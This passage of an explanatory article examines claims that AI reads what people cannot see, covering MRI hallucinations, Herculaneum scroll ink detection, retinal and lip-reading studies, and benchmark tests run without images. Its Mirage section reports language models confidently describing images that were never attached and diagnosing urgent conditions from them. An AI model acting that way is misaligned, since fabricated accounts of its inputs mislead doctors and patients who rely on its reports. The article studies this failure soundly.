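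The pasting method found ambiguous details. The researchers added blood vessels to one scan, removed them from another, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled space) in a third and added a cyst of the pineal gland to a fourth. All four edited scans looked realistic, but the network's reconstructions from their measurements showed none of the edits. If a patient had really had that cyst, the network would have produced a picture without it. In a fifth example, a larger mass did affect the measurements, and the part of it that they did not capture looked quite different from the original mass, so a program consistent with the measurements could not have invented that mass.

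In one of the MRI examples, the researchers repeated the reconstruction with different noise. In the region with the missing detail, the network's reconstructions were almost identical, and each new one was more than 90 times further from the true image than from the first reconstruction. A radiologist who repeated the calculation to check the result would have found it stable and would not have detected the error.

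They also replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed checks on similarity and consistency. The network's worst-case error rarely reached the theoretical minimum but was of the same order of magnitude. To reach the minimum, the network would have needed to output the average of the two possible ventricles, but it usually produced a picture that matched neither ventricle.

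The MRI results have two weaknesses. The simulation used a single receiver coil, while real scanners have several, and data from the extra coils could reveal some of these details. The researchers also judged by eye whether the edited scans were realistic, and a radiologist might have ruled one out.

The satellite experiment used images from Sentinel-2, a European mission that photographs the Earth's surface. A *diffusion model*, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, turned images with 10-metre pixels into images with 2.5-metre pixels, so each large pixel had to become 16 small ones. When the researchers edited intact buildings to look damaged, the picture was still realistic and its low-resolution version hardly changed. Nobody could tell from the low-resolution image alone whether those buildings were damaged. But when the researchers tried to remove a group of houses, the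 pasting method could only blur them, because houses leave a clear trace even in large pixels. A consistent program can therefore be trusted about whether the houses are present.

The collection had only 179 pairs of images, too few for the automatic search to find whole images that matched. The researchers cut them into more than 160,000 patches of 16 by 16 small pixels and searched those instead. They found many patches that looked different at high resolution but the same at low resolution. In some places, a patch of farmland fitted the measurements as well as the surrounding forest did. A field in the middle of a forest is unlikely but possible, so the search probably found some alternatives that are very improbable given their surroundings.

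On these patches, the diffusion model's worst-case error was close to the theoretical minimum. The researchers conclude that it gave answers near the middle of the feasible set and so avoided sharp details. The model apparently traded some sharpness for a smaller maximum error, which the MRI network mostly did not do.

### Faster scans in hospitals

Hospitals already use neural networks to speed up MRI. Shorter scans are more comfortable, reduce waiting lists and give patients less time to move and spoil the image. But Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warns that when scans are sped up too much, the software can add false lesions to the image or remove real ones.

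Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical comparison of brain scans by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, which tested Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial program from Siemens, on accelerated scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it was as good as or better than in standard scans for 95.7% of sequences (series of images made with particular scanner settings). But the program introduced new artefacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The boundaries of some structures, including the hippocampus and cerebellum, were less clear than in standard scans.

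In two of the patients, the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but they showed new spots in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that these spots were not lesions.

Iagaru and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. The 84.8% figure is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because it counts every sequence with a new artefact, even one that a radiologist is unlikely to mistake for a tumour, such as a faint band across the image. The quoted results don't show how many artefacts resembled disease or how many would have changed a diagnosis.

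Other clinical studies are more favourable. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared another version of Deep Resolve with conventional scans in 26 patients. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences, 28 of them of the brain, without knowing which method had produced each image. In *Deep learning-accelerated image reconstruction in back pain-MRI imaging*, a similar technique cut scanning time by about 61%, with no evidence of a difference in artefacts or diagnostic confidence.

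These results are compatible with those of Hakim and colleagues, who also found that image quality was usually as good or better. A quality rating depends mostly on how clear and natural a picture looks, and a convincing false detail may not lower it. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* gives an example from scans of the eye sockets. Two raters generally found the network's images sharper but were no more confident about detecting anything in them. One rater thought the network's images often showed the internal structure of tissues less well.

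Better reconstruction can still help doctors find disease. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared scans of 47 patients reconstructed with and without a network that increases resolution. Three readers detected brain metastases better in the higher-resolution images. The processing made signs that the scanner had already recorded easier for people to see, without adding any information.

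### Worst cases and real patients

A worst-case bound may be too pessimistic, because images of real brains are a tiny fraction of all possible arrays of pixels, and good knowledge of that fraction can make an ill-posed problem well-posed. If one parcel is always twice as heavy as the other, and the assistant knows which, the total determines both weights. The noiseless digit experiment seems to support this, since the network restored the pictures almost perfectly even though shrinking them had removed 640 dimensions.

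The worst-case kernel size in that experiment was zero because no two pictures in a finite collection shrank to exactly the same numbers. This would be true of almost any collection of photographs, and the set of all digits that people could write may well contain pairs that do shrink to the same numbers. Similarly, the MRI search found no ambiguous pair among more than 16,500 images, yet the researchers could easily make one by pasting in a cyst. So although the theory concerns the worst case, a diameter calculated from a finite collection can be too small.

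A stronger version of the objection is that rare alternatives should count for less. Suppose that 1% of the people whose scans produce a certain set of measurements have a cyst. A program that always draws a brain without a cyst is right for 99% of them, and its average error is very low. The worst-case bound gives both possibilities equal weight, so it is a poor guide to how accurate the pictures usually are. Gottschling, Iagaru and others have therefore also developed bounds on the average error.

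But the same program misses every cyst in this group. Doctors often order scans to find rare conditions, so an average over mostly healthy people can hide the errors that matter most. For this cyst, the picture adds no information to the 1% figure the doctor could have looked up beforehand.

The assumption that a patient belongs to a narrow class is also most likely to fail for unusual patients. If a program has learned only from healthy brains, it will turn measurements that fit both a healthy brain and a diseased one into a picture of a healthy brain. The picture will pass the consistency check and look normal. A tester would have to establish that the patient belongs to the class, but no general method is guaranteed to recognise inputs unlike those a network learned from. Iagaru and colleagues list this as an open problem, since several of their guarantees require realistic reconstructions.

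A program can learn from a larger training set that the cyst is possible, and if it returns several pictures, it can then include one with the cyst. To find out whether this patient has it, the hospital needs more evidence, such as a slower scan or a different sequence. The additional images provided that evidence for the two patients with spots in their temporal lobes.

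## Which claims to read what people cannot see have held up?

Reports that AI can read something invisible often call the result "superhuman", which can mean at least three things. The system may do better than people who have never practised the task, which is easy when the task takes training, as reading X-rays does. It may do better than experts who examine the same input. Or it may read a signal that nobody knew the input contained. This last result would be the most interesting but also the hardest to verify, because no expert can confirm the answers by looking at the input, and a program that invents plausible details can easily seem to have found such a signal.

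### Carbon ink on carbonised papyrus

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a library in Herculaneum, a Roman town near Naples, and turned its papyrus scrolls to carbon. Excavators found the scrolls in the eighteenth century, and many later attempts to unroll them damaged or destroyed them. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, count 659 inventory entries for unopened material, of which 179 may be complete or nearly complete scrolls. The works identified from the collection so far survive nowhere else, so there is no other copy to check a reading against, but also none that a model could have memorised.

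An X-ray scanner records how strongly each part of an object absorbs X-rays. Ink that contains metal stands out in the scan because it absorbs more than papyrus does. Most Herculaneum ink is made of carbon, and the eruption turned the papyrus to carbon, so the two absorb almost equally. Vesuvius Challenge, a contest that has paid people to help read the scrolls since 2023, offers beginners a practice scroll. The computer scientist Stephen Parsons wrote it with iron-based and carbon ink, then carbonised it in a cookie tin over a campfire. In scans, only the iron-based ink contrasts strongly with the papyrus.

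Carbon ink may also change the texture or relief of the surface, and some of it contains a little metal. It can shift X-ray waves slightly more or less than the papyrus does. The shifted waves interfere on their way to the detector and form fringes at the edges of objects, which software can convert into contrast. Moving the detector further away strengthens the fringes, but where the papyrus is densely packed, its fibres scatter the beam and blur the scan. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026) compares the sheets in these regions to a landscape behind haze.

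### From a scan to a transcription

Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues scanned the scrolls at the ESRF, a particle accelerator in Grenoble that produces very intense X-rays. Each scan is a grid of cubes called *voxels*, each 2.4 micrometres (µm) wide, and a full scan takes up about 20 terabytes.

The scan gives a brightness for every voxel but does not show which voxels belong to the same sheet. A neural network therefore marks the voxels that probably lie on the written side of the papyrus, and software fits a mesh to them. Where layers are pressed together, the mesh can jump from one turn of the scroll to the next, which would join half a line of text to half of an unrelated line. People look for these jumps and correct them by hand. For PHerc. 1667, the first scroll the team read completely, this took about 25 hours for each of 31 turns. Software then flattens the mesh and takes 65 samples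 along a line through every point of the sheet, covering a depth of 0.15 millimetres.

A second network looks for ink in small blocks of this flattened scan. The researchers trained it on three fragments that had come off other scrolls. The writing on these fragments is exposed, so infrared photographs show where the ink is, and the researchers aligned those photographs with X-ray scans of the same fragments. The network estimates the probability of ink at each point on a hidden sheet. The team joins the results into one long image, which papyrologists, scholars of ancient papyri, transcribe by eye.

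### What the surface alone reveals

Opened fragments also allow a stricter test of whether ink leaves a readable trace. In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether carbon ink can be found from the shape of the surface alone, without using colour or density. They made height maps of 16 letters from three papyri, using a microscope that could detect height differences of 8 nanometres. Each pixel was 0.34 µm wide. They outlined the ink on ordinary photographs of the same letters, trained networks to find it from the height maps, and tested each network on letters left out of its training.

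They scored the results with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the area that the prediction and the true ink share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. If the network marks 100 pixels, the ink covers 100 pixels, and 89 of them are the same, the score is 0.89. The median score on the finest maps was 0.890, although people cannot see the letters in them. The papyrus fibres and the slope of the sheet dominate those maps.

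The researchers then coarsened the maps by averaging blocks of pixels. They trained a new network at each resolution, and also tested the network trained on the finest maps on coarsened ones. The median scores for some of the resolutions were:

| Pixel size | Trained at the same resolution | Trained at 0.34 µm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 µm | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| 0.68 µm | 0.817 | 0.881 |
| 1.02 µm | 0.754 | 0.758 |
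| 2.04 µm | 0.516 | 0.494 |
| 3.40 µm | 0.483 | 0.029 |
| 10.88 µm | 0.467 | 0.007 |

At 0.68 µm, a network trained on the coarser maps scored 0.817, but that was not the limit of the input. The network trained on fine maps scored 0.881 on maps coarsened to the same degree. The researchers first enlarged these maps to the original number of pixels, but enlarging cannot add information. A developer who had only the coarser maps might have wrongly concluded from the score of 0.817 that the rest of the information was gone.

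This is probably because small features are hard to discover in coarse maps but easier to recognise once a network has learned them from fine ones. The advantage of training on fine maps disappears at about 1 µm. At 3.40 µm, the network trained on fine maps finds almost nothing, while the one trained at that resolution scores 0.483. A different network or more examples could improve the scores in both columns of the table, so neither column shows the best possible score for coarse maps.

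Even a Dice score of 0.483 may be only weak evidence that a network detected ink. If ink covers 30% of a map, marking the entire map as ink gives a score of 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3), or 0.46. The study does not report this baseline score. The networks' scores barely change between 2 and 11 µm, which is consistent with their having found almost no usable signal at any of those resolutions.

The networks were less reliable on papyri they had not been trained on. When the researchers trained on two papyri and tested on the remaining one, the average score was 0.691 at the finest resolution. The median was 0.817 for one papyrus and 0.757 for another, but only 0.475 for the third. With four or five samples from each papyrus, it is hard to say whether the third is unusual or such failures are common.

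The researchers also checked whether the network could have used a shortcut. The microscope had failed to measure between 1% and 2% of the pixels, and if most of these had been on ink, the network could have used the gaps to find it. But the gaps were about as common on bare papyrus as on ink. The microscope could still have measured slightly wrong heights where ink reflects light differently. The network would then be responding partly to the ink's optical properties, which an X-ray scan does not record.

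### The first complete reading

The scans of whole scrolls have 2.4 µm voxels, a resolution at which the networks that used only height did poorly. But X-ray scans also contain density differences and traces of structure below the surface, so the height study does not set a limit for them. In June 2026 the team announced that it had read PHerc. 1667 from beginning to end at this resolution.

"Complete" here means everything left of the scroll, PHerc. 1667. Earlier attempts to open it had reduced it to a core 2 centimetres thick and 8 centimetres high, less than half its original height. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues unwrapped 1,231 square centimetres of papyrus, of which about 860 are preserved writing surface, with the lower parts of 22 columns. Nine papyrologists transcribed the columns, but some contain only traces, and nobody could confidently decipher the ink on an area of 33 square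 centimetres. The text, which includes the passage "we will inquire into something, but we will not grasp it", is about ethics and probably comes from a Stoic author.

A program trained on Greek text could have invented sentences like this, much as the MRI network drew normal anatomy where a patient had a cyst. The team therefore never trained the ink network on letters, words or transcriptions. The network also processes only a window about 0.6 millimetres wide at a time. The letters in this scroll are 5 to 6 millimetres high, so a window covers roughly one eightieth of a letter's area. It may contain part of a stroke, but it does not show which letter or word the stroke belongs to.

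This makes the Greek itself good evidence. The network could wrongly mark a crack or a fibre as ink, but such errors could hardly produce many columns of grammatical sentences on a single subject by chance. An error in a single letter is much more likely, because a scholar who expects a certain word may see its last letter in a few stray marks.

The papyrologists had rules to limit this. They accepted a reading only if the mesh followed the papyrus closely, the letter shapes stayed the same when the software repeated the process, and other papyrologists agreed. In the transcription, a dot under a letter marks it as uncertain, and square brackets enclose letters that scholars supplied where the papyrus is lost. However, all nine papyrologists worked from the same processed images. Their agreement is evidence that they read those images correctly, but a false stroke in the images could have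 misled them all.

In 2023, contestants read several columns of another scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, by using a network to find the ink in a scan with 7.91 µm pixels. In the new, finer scan, deposits of ink are bright enough for people to see without a network. They coincide with the letters that the network had found, which confirms the 2023 reading. The ink of PHerc. 1667 is less visible, so its individual letters have not passed the same test, but the match in PHerc. Paris. 4 shows that the 2023 method did not mostly invent letters.

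Higher resolution also helped with PHerc. 1667. The team rescanned part of it with 1.1 µm pixels and could read passages that had been illegible. In one example from Vesuvius Challenge, the 2.4 µm scan shows only two legible words, meaning roughly "the things to come", while the finer scan also shows the words before and after them. A finer scan is a different input, so the limit on what can be read from it is also different. Scanning a whole scroll this way is not yet practical, because halving the width of the voxels multiplies their number by eight.

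### Training on the model's own predictions

After training on the fragments, the network found some ink in PHerc. 1667, but much of it was faint. The researchers improved the results by *pseudo-labelling*, training a model on labels that come partly from its own predictions. They ran the network on the scroll, an expert selected and corrected the places where it seemed to have found ink, and they trained it again with these places as examples. They did this five times, using three columns of text.

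The model can reinforce its own mistakes. For example, if it marks a crack as ink, the expert may accept the mark because it looks like the edge of a letter. In the next round, the model learns that cracks of this kind are ink and marks more of them, with greater confidence. The picture becomes cleaner with each round whether the model is getting better at finding ink or at repeating an error. The expert can also introduce knowledge of Greek that the model lacks, for instance by approving strokes that complete a familiar letter.

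To see whether the extra labels helped elsewhere, the researchers trained a series of networks on successive sets of labels from one part of the scroll and applied them to a column kept out of training. More text became visible in that column with each set. Networks that had only memorised the labelled strokes could not have done this. But nobody knows exactly where the ink is in the held-out column, so the researchers judged the improvement by eye. If the networks had learned to mark some kinds of crack as ink, they would have marked them there too.

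Stronger evidence comes from before the first round of pseudo-labelling. Vesuvius Challenge reports that letters appeared when it applied a network trained only on fragments to a high-resolution scan of PHerc. 1667. Nobody had yet labelled those letters, so pseudo-labelling cannot have produced them. It did make the writing clearer and more complete, but strokes that appeared only in later rounds are the most likely to be wrong.

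Scores can hide this problem. Vesuvius Challenge reports that autonomous AI agents designing ink detectors nearly doubled the Dice score on PHerc. 1667 with a network trained only on a different scroll. The higher score means that the network's predictions agree much better with pseudo-labels, which earlier networks produced and people corrected. If those labels include cracks, a network that marks the same cracks gets a higher score. Ordinary leakage is also a risk. In September 2026, Vesuvius Challenge paid a contributor for fixing a bug that had caused leakage in the software for training 3D ink models.

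A failure to find ink is also hard to interpret. In some scrolls, the networks improve for a few rounds and then stop improving, and in others they find little or nothing convincing. The scan may lack the signal, the mesh may be slightly off the surface, or the ink may differ from the ink in the training examples. The Vesuvius Challenge lists how to distinguish "no ink" from "no ink recovered yet" among its unsolved problems.

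### New letters in autumn 2026

Contestants have since found writing in several more scrolls. The Vesuvius Challenge awards $50,000 for the first ten letters found within four square centimetres of a previously unread scroll. It awarded two of these prizes in October 2026, for PHerc. 306B and PHerc. 343, and three in November. The November winners found the Greek for "of this man" in PHerc. 846A, a word that presumably means "all things together" in PHerc. 846B, and a phrase that may mean "and to the difference" in PHerc. 211.

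Because these finds are short, each letter matters more than it would in a text of many columns. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026), in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, describe how one uncertain letter delayed a prize. The organisers received 25 submissions for this scroll, several of which showed the same spot. For almost a month, the papyrologists could read the eight letters τοδιαυτο but could not agree on the next marks, which looked like either a mu or a nu. Then Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill submitted a clearer image. It showed a stroke that identified the marks as an alpha, formed like an earlier one in the same line, followed by an iota. With these ten letters, the papyrologists could read a phrase that means "that which is in itself desirable" and has parallels in Aristotle and other philosophers.

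The matching shape of the two alphas is evidence from the image itself. The parallels in other authors make the phrase more probable, but they are prior knowledge, and the papyrologists still marked four of its later letters as uncertain. When many teams process the same spot and the organisers wait for an image that meets the target, small random differences between images could also eventually turn an ambiguous mark into a letter. Finding the same letters in a new scan would help rule this out.

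Several teams have found the same letters, which is reassuring, but the teams are not fully independent. According to Vesuvius Challenge, most submissions for these prizes now use the same ink detector, which works on scans with voxels of 9.6 µm. An error in that detector could appear in all the submissions that use it. Coarse scans can also miss ink that finer ones show. In Vesuvius Challenge's *Multiple scrolls now show Greek letters*, a tau that is clear in a scan at about 2 µm appears only as scattered spots at 9 µm.

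The scroll readings therefore hold up well for continuous text and less firmly for isolated letters. They are superhuman in that no expert could have transcribed PHerc. 1667 from the raw scan. The signal was not a complete surprise, because researchers already suspected that ink changes the papyrus's surface, and people who study the flattened scans long enough can learn to spot a crackled texture where there is ink.

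### Sex from retinal photographs

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They did not know that these photographs also show a patient's sex until Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google published *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018). Their network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

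A network that predicts sex from retinal photographs could score well on photographs from one source by using context, such as a camera that one clinic used mostly for men. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), by Edward Korot and colleagues, reports a test on outside photographs. The team of clinicians used software that requires no programming to train a network on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on other photographs from the same study, and an accuracy of 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital.

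Most of the eight-point drop probably came from the change in population, rather than from the network's reliance on something peculiar to UK Biobank. Many of the hospital's patients had disease in the fovea, the small pit in the retina that provides the sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4% of the eyes with such disease and 85.4% of the healthy ones. Its accuracy in healthy eyes was almost as high as on UK Biobank photographs. The lower accuracy in diseased eyes also suggests that the fovea contains some of the information, although disease there may change other parts of the picture too.

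Finding out what the networks used was harder. Poplin and colleagues mapped the areas that most influenced the prediction. The maps highlighted the blood vessels, the area around the fovea and the disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These are the main structures in any retinal photograph, and such maps show where the useful information was but not what it was.

Parsa Delavari and colleagues went further in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They trained a network to recognise sex, studied maps of the areas it relied on, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Then they measured these features in photographs they had not used to form these guesses. Nine differences appeared in the first new set, and five of those appeared again in a second. In male eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer on average, with more branches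 and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than people with no medical training. Afterwards they did significantly better.

This is the clearest case of AI finding a signal that nobody knew was there. The prediction worked in another hospital, the researchers could measure some of the differences without the network, and people learned to see them. Some of the network's accuracy may come from features other than the five identified so far. Claims that networks can recognise a patient's race or type of insurance from chest X-rays need the same kind of follow-up, because those networks could be getting much of the answer from context.

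### Sounds that look the same on the lips

Lip movements clearly carry some information about speech, since many deaf people lip-read every day, but it is uncertain how much of a transcript comes from the lips. To say p, b or m, a speaker closes both lips and opens them again. The differences between these sounds are mostly hidden. The vocal cords start to vibrate earlier for b than for p, and for m the air escapes through the nose. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" therefore look almost identical in a silent video. Phoneticians call a group of sounds that look alike a *viseme*.

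If "pat", "bat" and "mat" look exactly alike on the lips and are equally likely, no lip-reader can correctly identify one spoken on its own more than a third of the time. In "the cat sat on the mat", the last word is easy to identify. The lip movements rule out "sofa", and knowledge of English makes "pat" and "bat" very unlikely. Using this context is legitimate because the earlier words are also visible in the video. A whole sentence can therefore have a lower minimum error than the same words seen one at a time.

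Knowledge of language helps only when the other words make one answer more likely. In "I met Pat yesterday", the name could just as well be Matt. As with the smeared digit, a system can do no better than choose the more likely name every time.

Machines have beaten human lip-readers in direct comparisons. *LipNet* (2016), by Yannis Assael and colleagues, tested a network against hearing-impaired students, and the network made far fewer errors. But every test sentence had six words in a fixed pattern, such as "place blue at B two now", with only four choices for most of the words. A system that had learned the pattern only had to choose among the words allowed in each position.

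The letter in the fourth position is an exception, because it can be any of 25 letters and the rest of the sentence gives no clue to it. B and P differ only in their first sound. If they looked exactly alike and all letters were equally common, a system would get the letter wrong in at least half of the sentences that contain a B or a P, or at least 4% of all sentences. That would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the *word error rate*, the usual measure, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. A system can therefore have a low word error rate even if it only guesses between sounds that look alike.

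In *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (2017), Joon Son Chung and colleagues tested a network on ordinary speech from BBC television. A professional lip-reader who was given a sample of the clips made more errors than the network. This supports the claim that machines can do better than experts on short clips of broadcast speech. But the network had also learned from many similar programmes which words tend to follow one another, so the result does not show that it detected finer lip movements. A professional who knows the speaker and the subject also has more information in everyday work than an isolated clip provides.

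A better language model can therefore improve a lip-reading system without extracting more information from the video. The transcripts will be more natural and usually more accurate, but the remaining errors can be harder to notice. For example, if the speaker said "I met Pat yesterday" and the system wrote "I met Matt yesterday", nothing in the transcript would look wrong.

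## How can a model score well without the evidence it is meant to read?

A lip-reading system that writes "Matt" for "Pat" has at least used the video to narrow down the sounds. Some models score well without using their input at all, and others rely on something in the input other than the evidence they are said to read. Given the smeared digit, a model of the first kind would answer "3" whatever the picture showed, because 3s are common in the post. A model of the second kind would use the grey border that the scanner left. Removing the picture exposes the first model, because its score stays the same, but not the second, because the border disappears along with the digit.

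### Answers about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) removed the images from six widely used tests of visual understanding, three on general subjects and three on radiology, microscopy and medicine. They gave the remaining text to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the end of 2025. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

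The models often answered as if nothing was missing. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 200 questions about images that they had not attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows. Every model they tested confidently described non-existent images, on average more than 60% of the time. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers call such an invented image a *mirage*. When they falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, it often diagnosed urgent conditions, such as a heart attack or melanoma. If a hospital's software lost an image on the way to the model, a doctor might receive a diagnosis instead of an error message.

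The 70–80% figure makes the tests look easier to pass without images than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. The radiology test, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a coin toss gets half of them right. If a model scores 70% with the images, a coin toss would keep 71% of that accuracy. MicroVQA, the microscopy test, has five options per question, so random guessing gets about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting 20% from both scores reduces this to 57%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same correction reduces the figure from 47% to 25%.

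Asadi and colleagues state that, on every test, each model scored more points without images than it gained when the images were added, but figures elsewhere in their paper include exceptions. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points, which is more than it scored without them. Even with these exceptions, the models did much better than chance without images.

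Some of that success comes from legitimate knowledge. A question that describes a patient's age and symptoms makes some diagnoses more likely than others, and a good doctor would use this too. Some probably comes from familiarity with the tests, which are public and may have been in the training data. Telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the test raised its scores on both tests where the researchers tried this, although the name contains no medical information.

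### Being told to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, testers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, its score was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

The researchers suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but that when it behaves as if an image were there, it also draws on hidden patterns linking the test's questions and answers. This is plausible, but they tested it on only one model and did not examine what happened inside it. The warning may also have lowered the score simply by making the task more confusing. The model was first told to answer from the image, then told that the image had been removed and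 asked for a guess with reasons.

Whatever the reason for the lower score, the warning did not remove any information about the answer. The same model scored higher on the same question text without the warning, so the lower score can't be the highest the text allows. A tester who relies on it will underestimate how much of the test can be passed without the evidence.

A model trained to answer without the images can do even better. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays it had never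 received.

The small model probably hadn't memorised the test, because its developers released it about nine months before ReXVQA. The model must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions. For example, if whoever wrote the wrong options tended to choose rarer diseases than the right one, a model could learn to pick the most common disease.

The comparison with radiologists was uneven, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. The result still shows that outscoring radiologists on this test isn't evidence that a model reads the X-rays. But it doesn't show that the larger models didn't use the X-rays, since a model may use an image even when it could have answered the question without it.

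### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean existing tests, which they call B-Clean. They give each model the whole test without images and note which questions it answers correctly. They then remove every question that at least one of the models got right, and compare the same models on the remaining questions with the images restored. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of each of three tests. The arrows show each model's accuracy with images before and after cleaning:

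| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removes some questions only because a model guessed correctly, so its removal rate doesn't show that three quarters of the questions were faulty. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that all three miss is 0.8³, or 51%, so B-Clean would remove 49% of the questions from a test that is impossible to answer without images. With four options it would remove 58%, and with yes-or-no questions 88%. Asadi and colleagues themselves say that the high removal rates don't necessarily mean the tests are bad.

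The overlap between the models' correct answers also suggests that luck played a large part. If certain MicroVQA questions gave away their answers, the three models should mostly have been right about the same ones. Without images, they got 44%, 45% and 32% of the questions right. If these successes had been unrelated, B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions, and it removed 77%. A second run might well have removed a rather different set. The models overlapped more on the other two tests, where B-Clean removed about 75% of the questions, compared with the 82% and 85% expected if the successes were unrelated.

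The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret, because the method selects questions on which the models' first guess was wrong. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question would score zero on the cleaned test, because B-Clean removed every question it could get right. If it instead picked a new option at random each time, it would score 20% on MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, or 37 correct answers out of 240, when random guessing would give about 48. This could be bad luck, or GPT-5.1 may have repeated some of its wrong guesses when it had the images.

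All three models score close to chance on the cleaned MicroVQA questions, but their answers to the removed questions suggest that they can read at least some microscope images. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 661 of the 802 removed questions correctly with images and 335 without. It evidently used the images for hundreds of questions that B-Clean discarded, many of them only because another model had guessed right.

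The questions that remain after cleaning are likely to be harder than average. Suppose a set of questions describes smokers who have lost weight and asks what their X-rays show. The answer is a tumour for 80% and tuberculosis for 20%. A model without images answers "tumour" every time, so cleaning removes all the tumour cases and leaves only the tuberculosis. If an X-ray is too faint to distinguish the two, "tumour" is still the best answer because it is more common among these patients, but it is wrong on every remaining question.

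The cleaned MMMU-Pro scores are better evidence, and they show that the models do read many of the images. None of the three models had answered any of these 428 questions correctly without images, but with images they got 67–73% right, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, and that some remaining questions may be answerable without images. They don't claim that models never use images. They stress that the ranking changed on two of the three tests. In both cases, though, two models swapped places with final scores no more than two points apart, and with about 500 questions, chance could easily produce such a swap.

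### Using one image out of several

A model can also score well by using only part of its input. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 public tests in which each question comes with several images. These tests are supposed to measure skills like comparing two scans to see whether a tumour has grown, which requires both images. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%.

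The 3.0% is far lower than the three quarters that B-Clean removed, but the two figures come from different tests and different rules. B-Clean discards a question if any model gets it right without images, even by luck. Cho and colleagues first discarded 545 questions that four models all answered correctly from one image, in every rotation of the answer options. A model that guesses among four options has a 1 in 256 chance of being right in all four rotations. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, then judged whether the text or a single image was enough to answer each remaining question, and a person resolved their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with these verdicts about 83% of the time, which is also how often they agreed with each other.

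To measure how much models depend on a single image, Cho and colleagues turned the other images grey and calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\text{accuracy with one image} - \text{accuracy with text only}}{\text{accuracy with all images} - \text{accuracy with text only}}.$$

If a model scores 40% from the text alone, 50% with one image and 60% with all of them, ρ is 0.5. Unlike the ratio in the Stanford study, ρ leaves out what the model can get from the text or by luck. Across 23 open models, the median ρ was 0.78 on questions the audit had removed and 0.18 on those it had kept. This mainly confirms that the audit sorted the questions well.

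Three of the models often answered as if they had only part of the evidence, even when they had all they needed. Cho and colleagues gave them questions that do require several images, along with all the images. Between 75% and 85% of the wrong answers matched an answer that the same model gave when it saw just one of the images, compared with the 46–53% expected if wrong options were picked at random.

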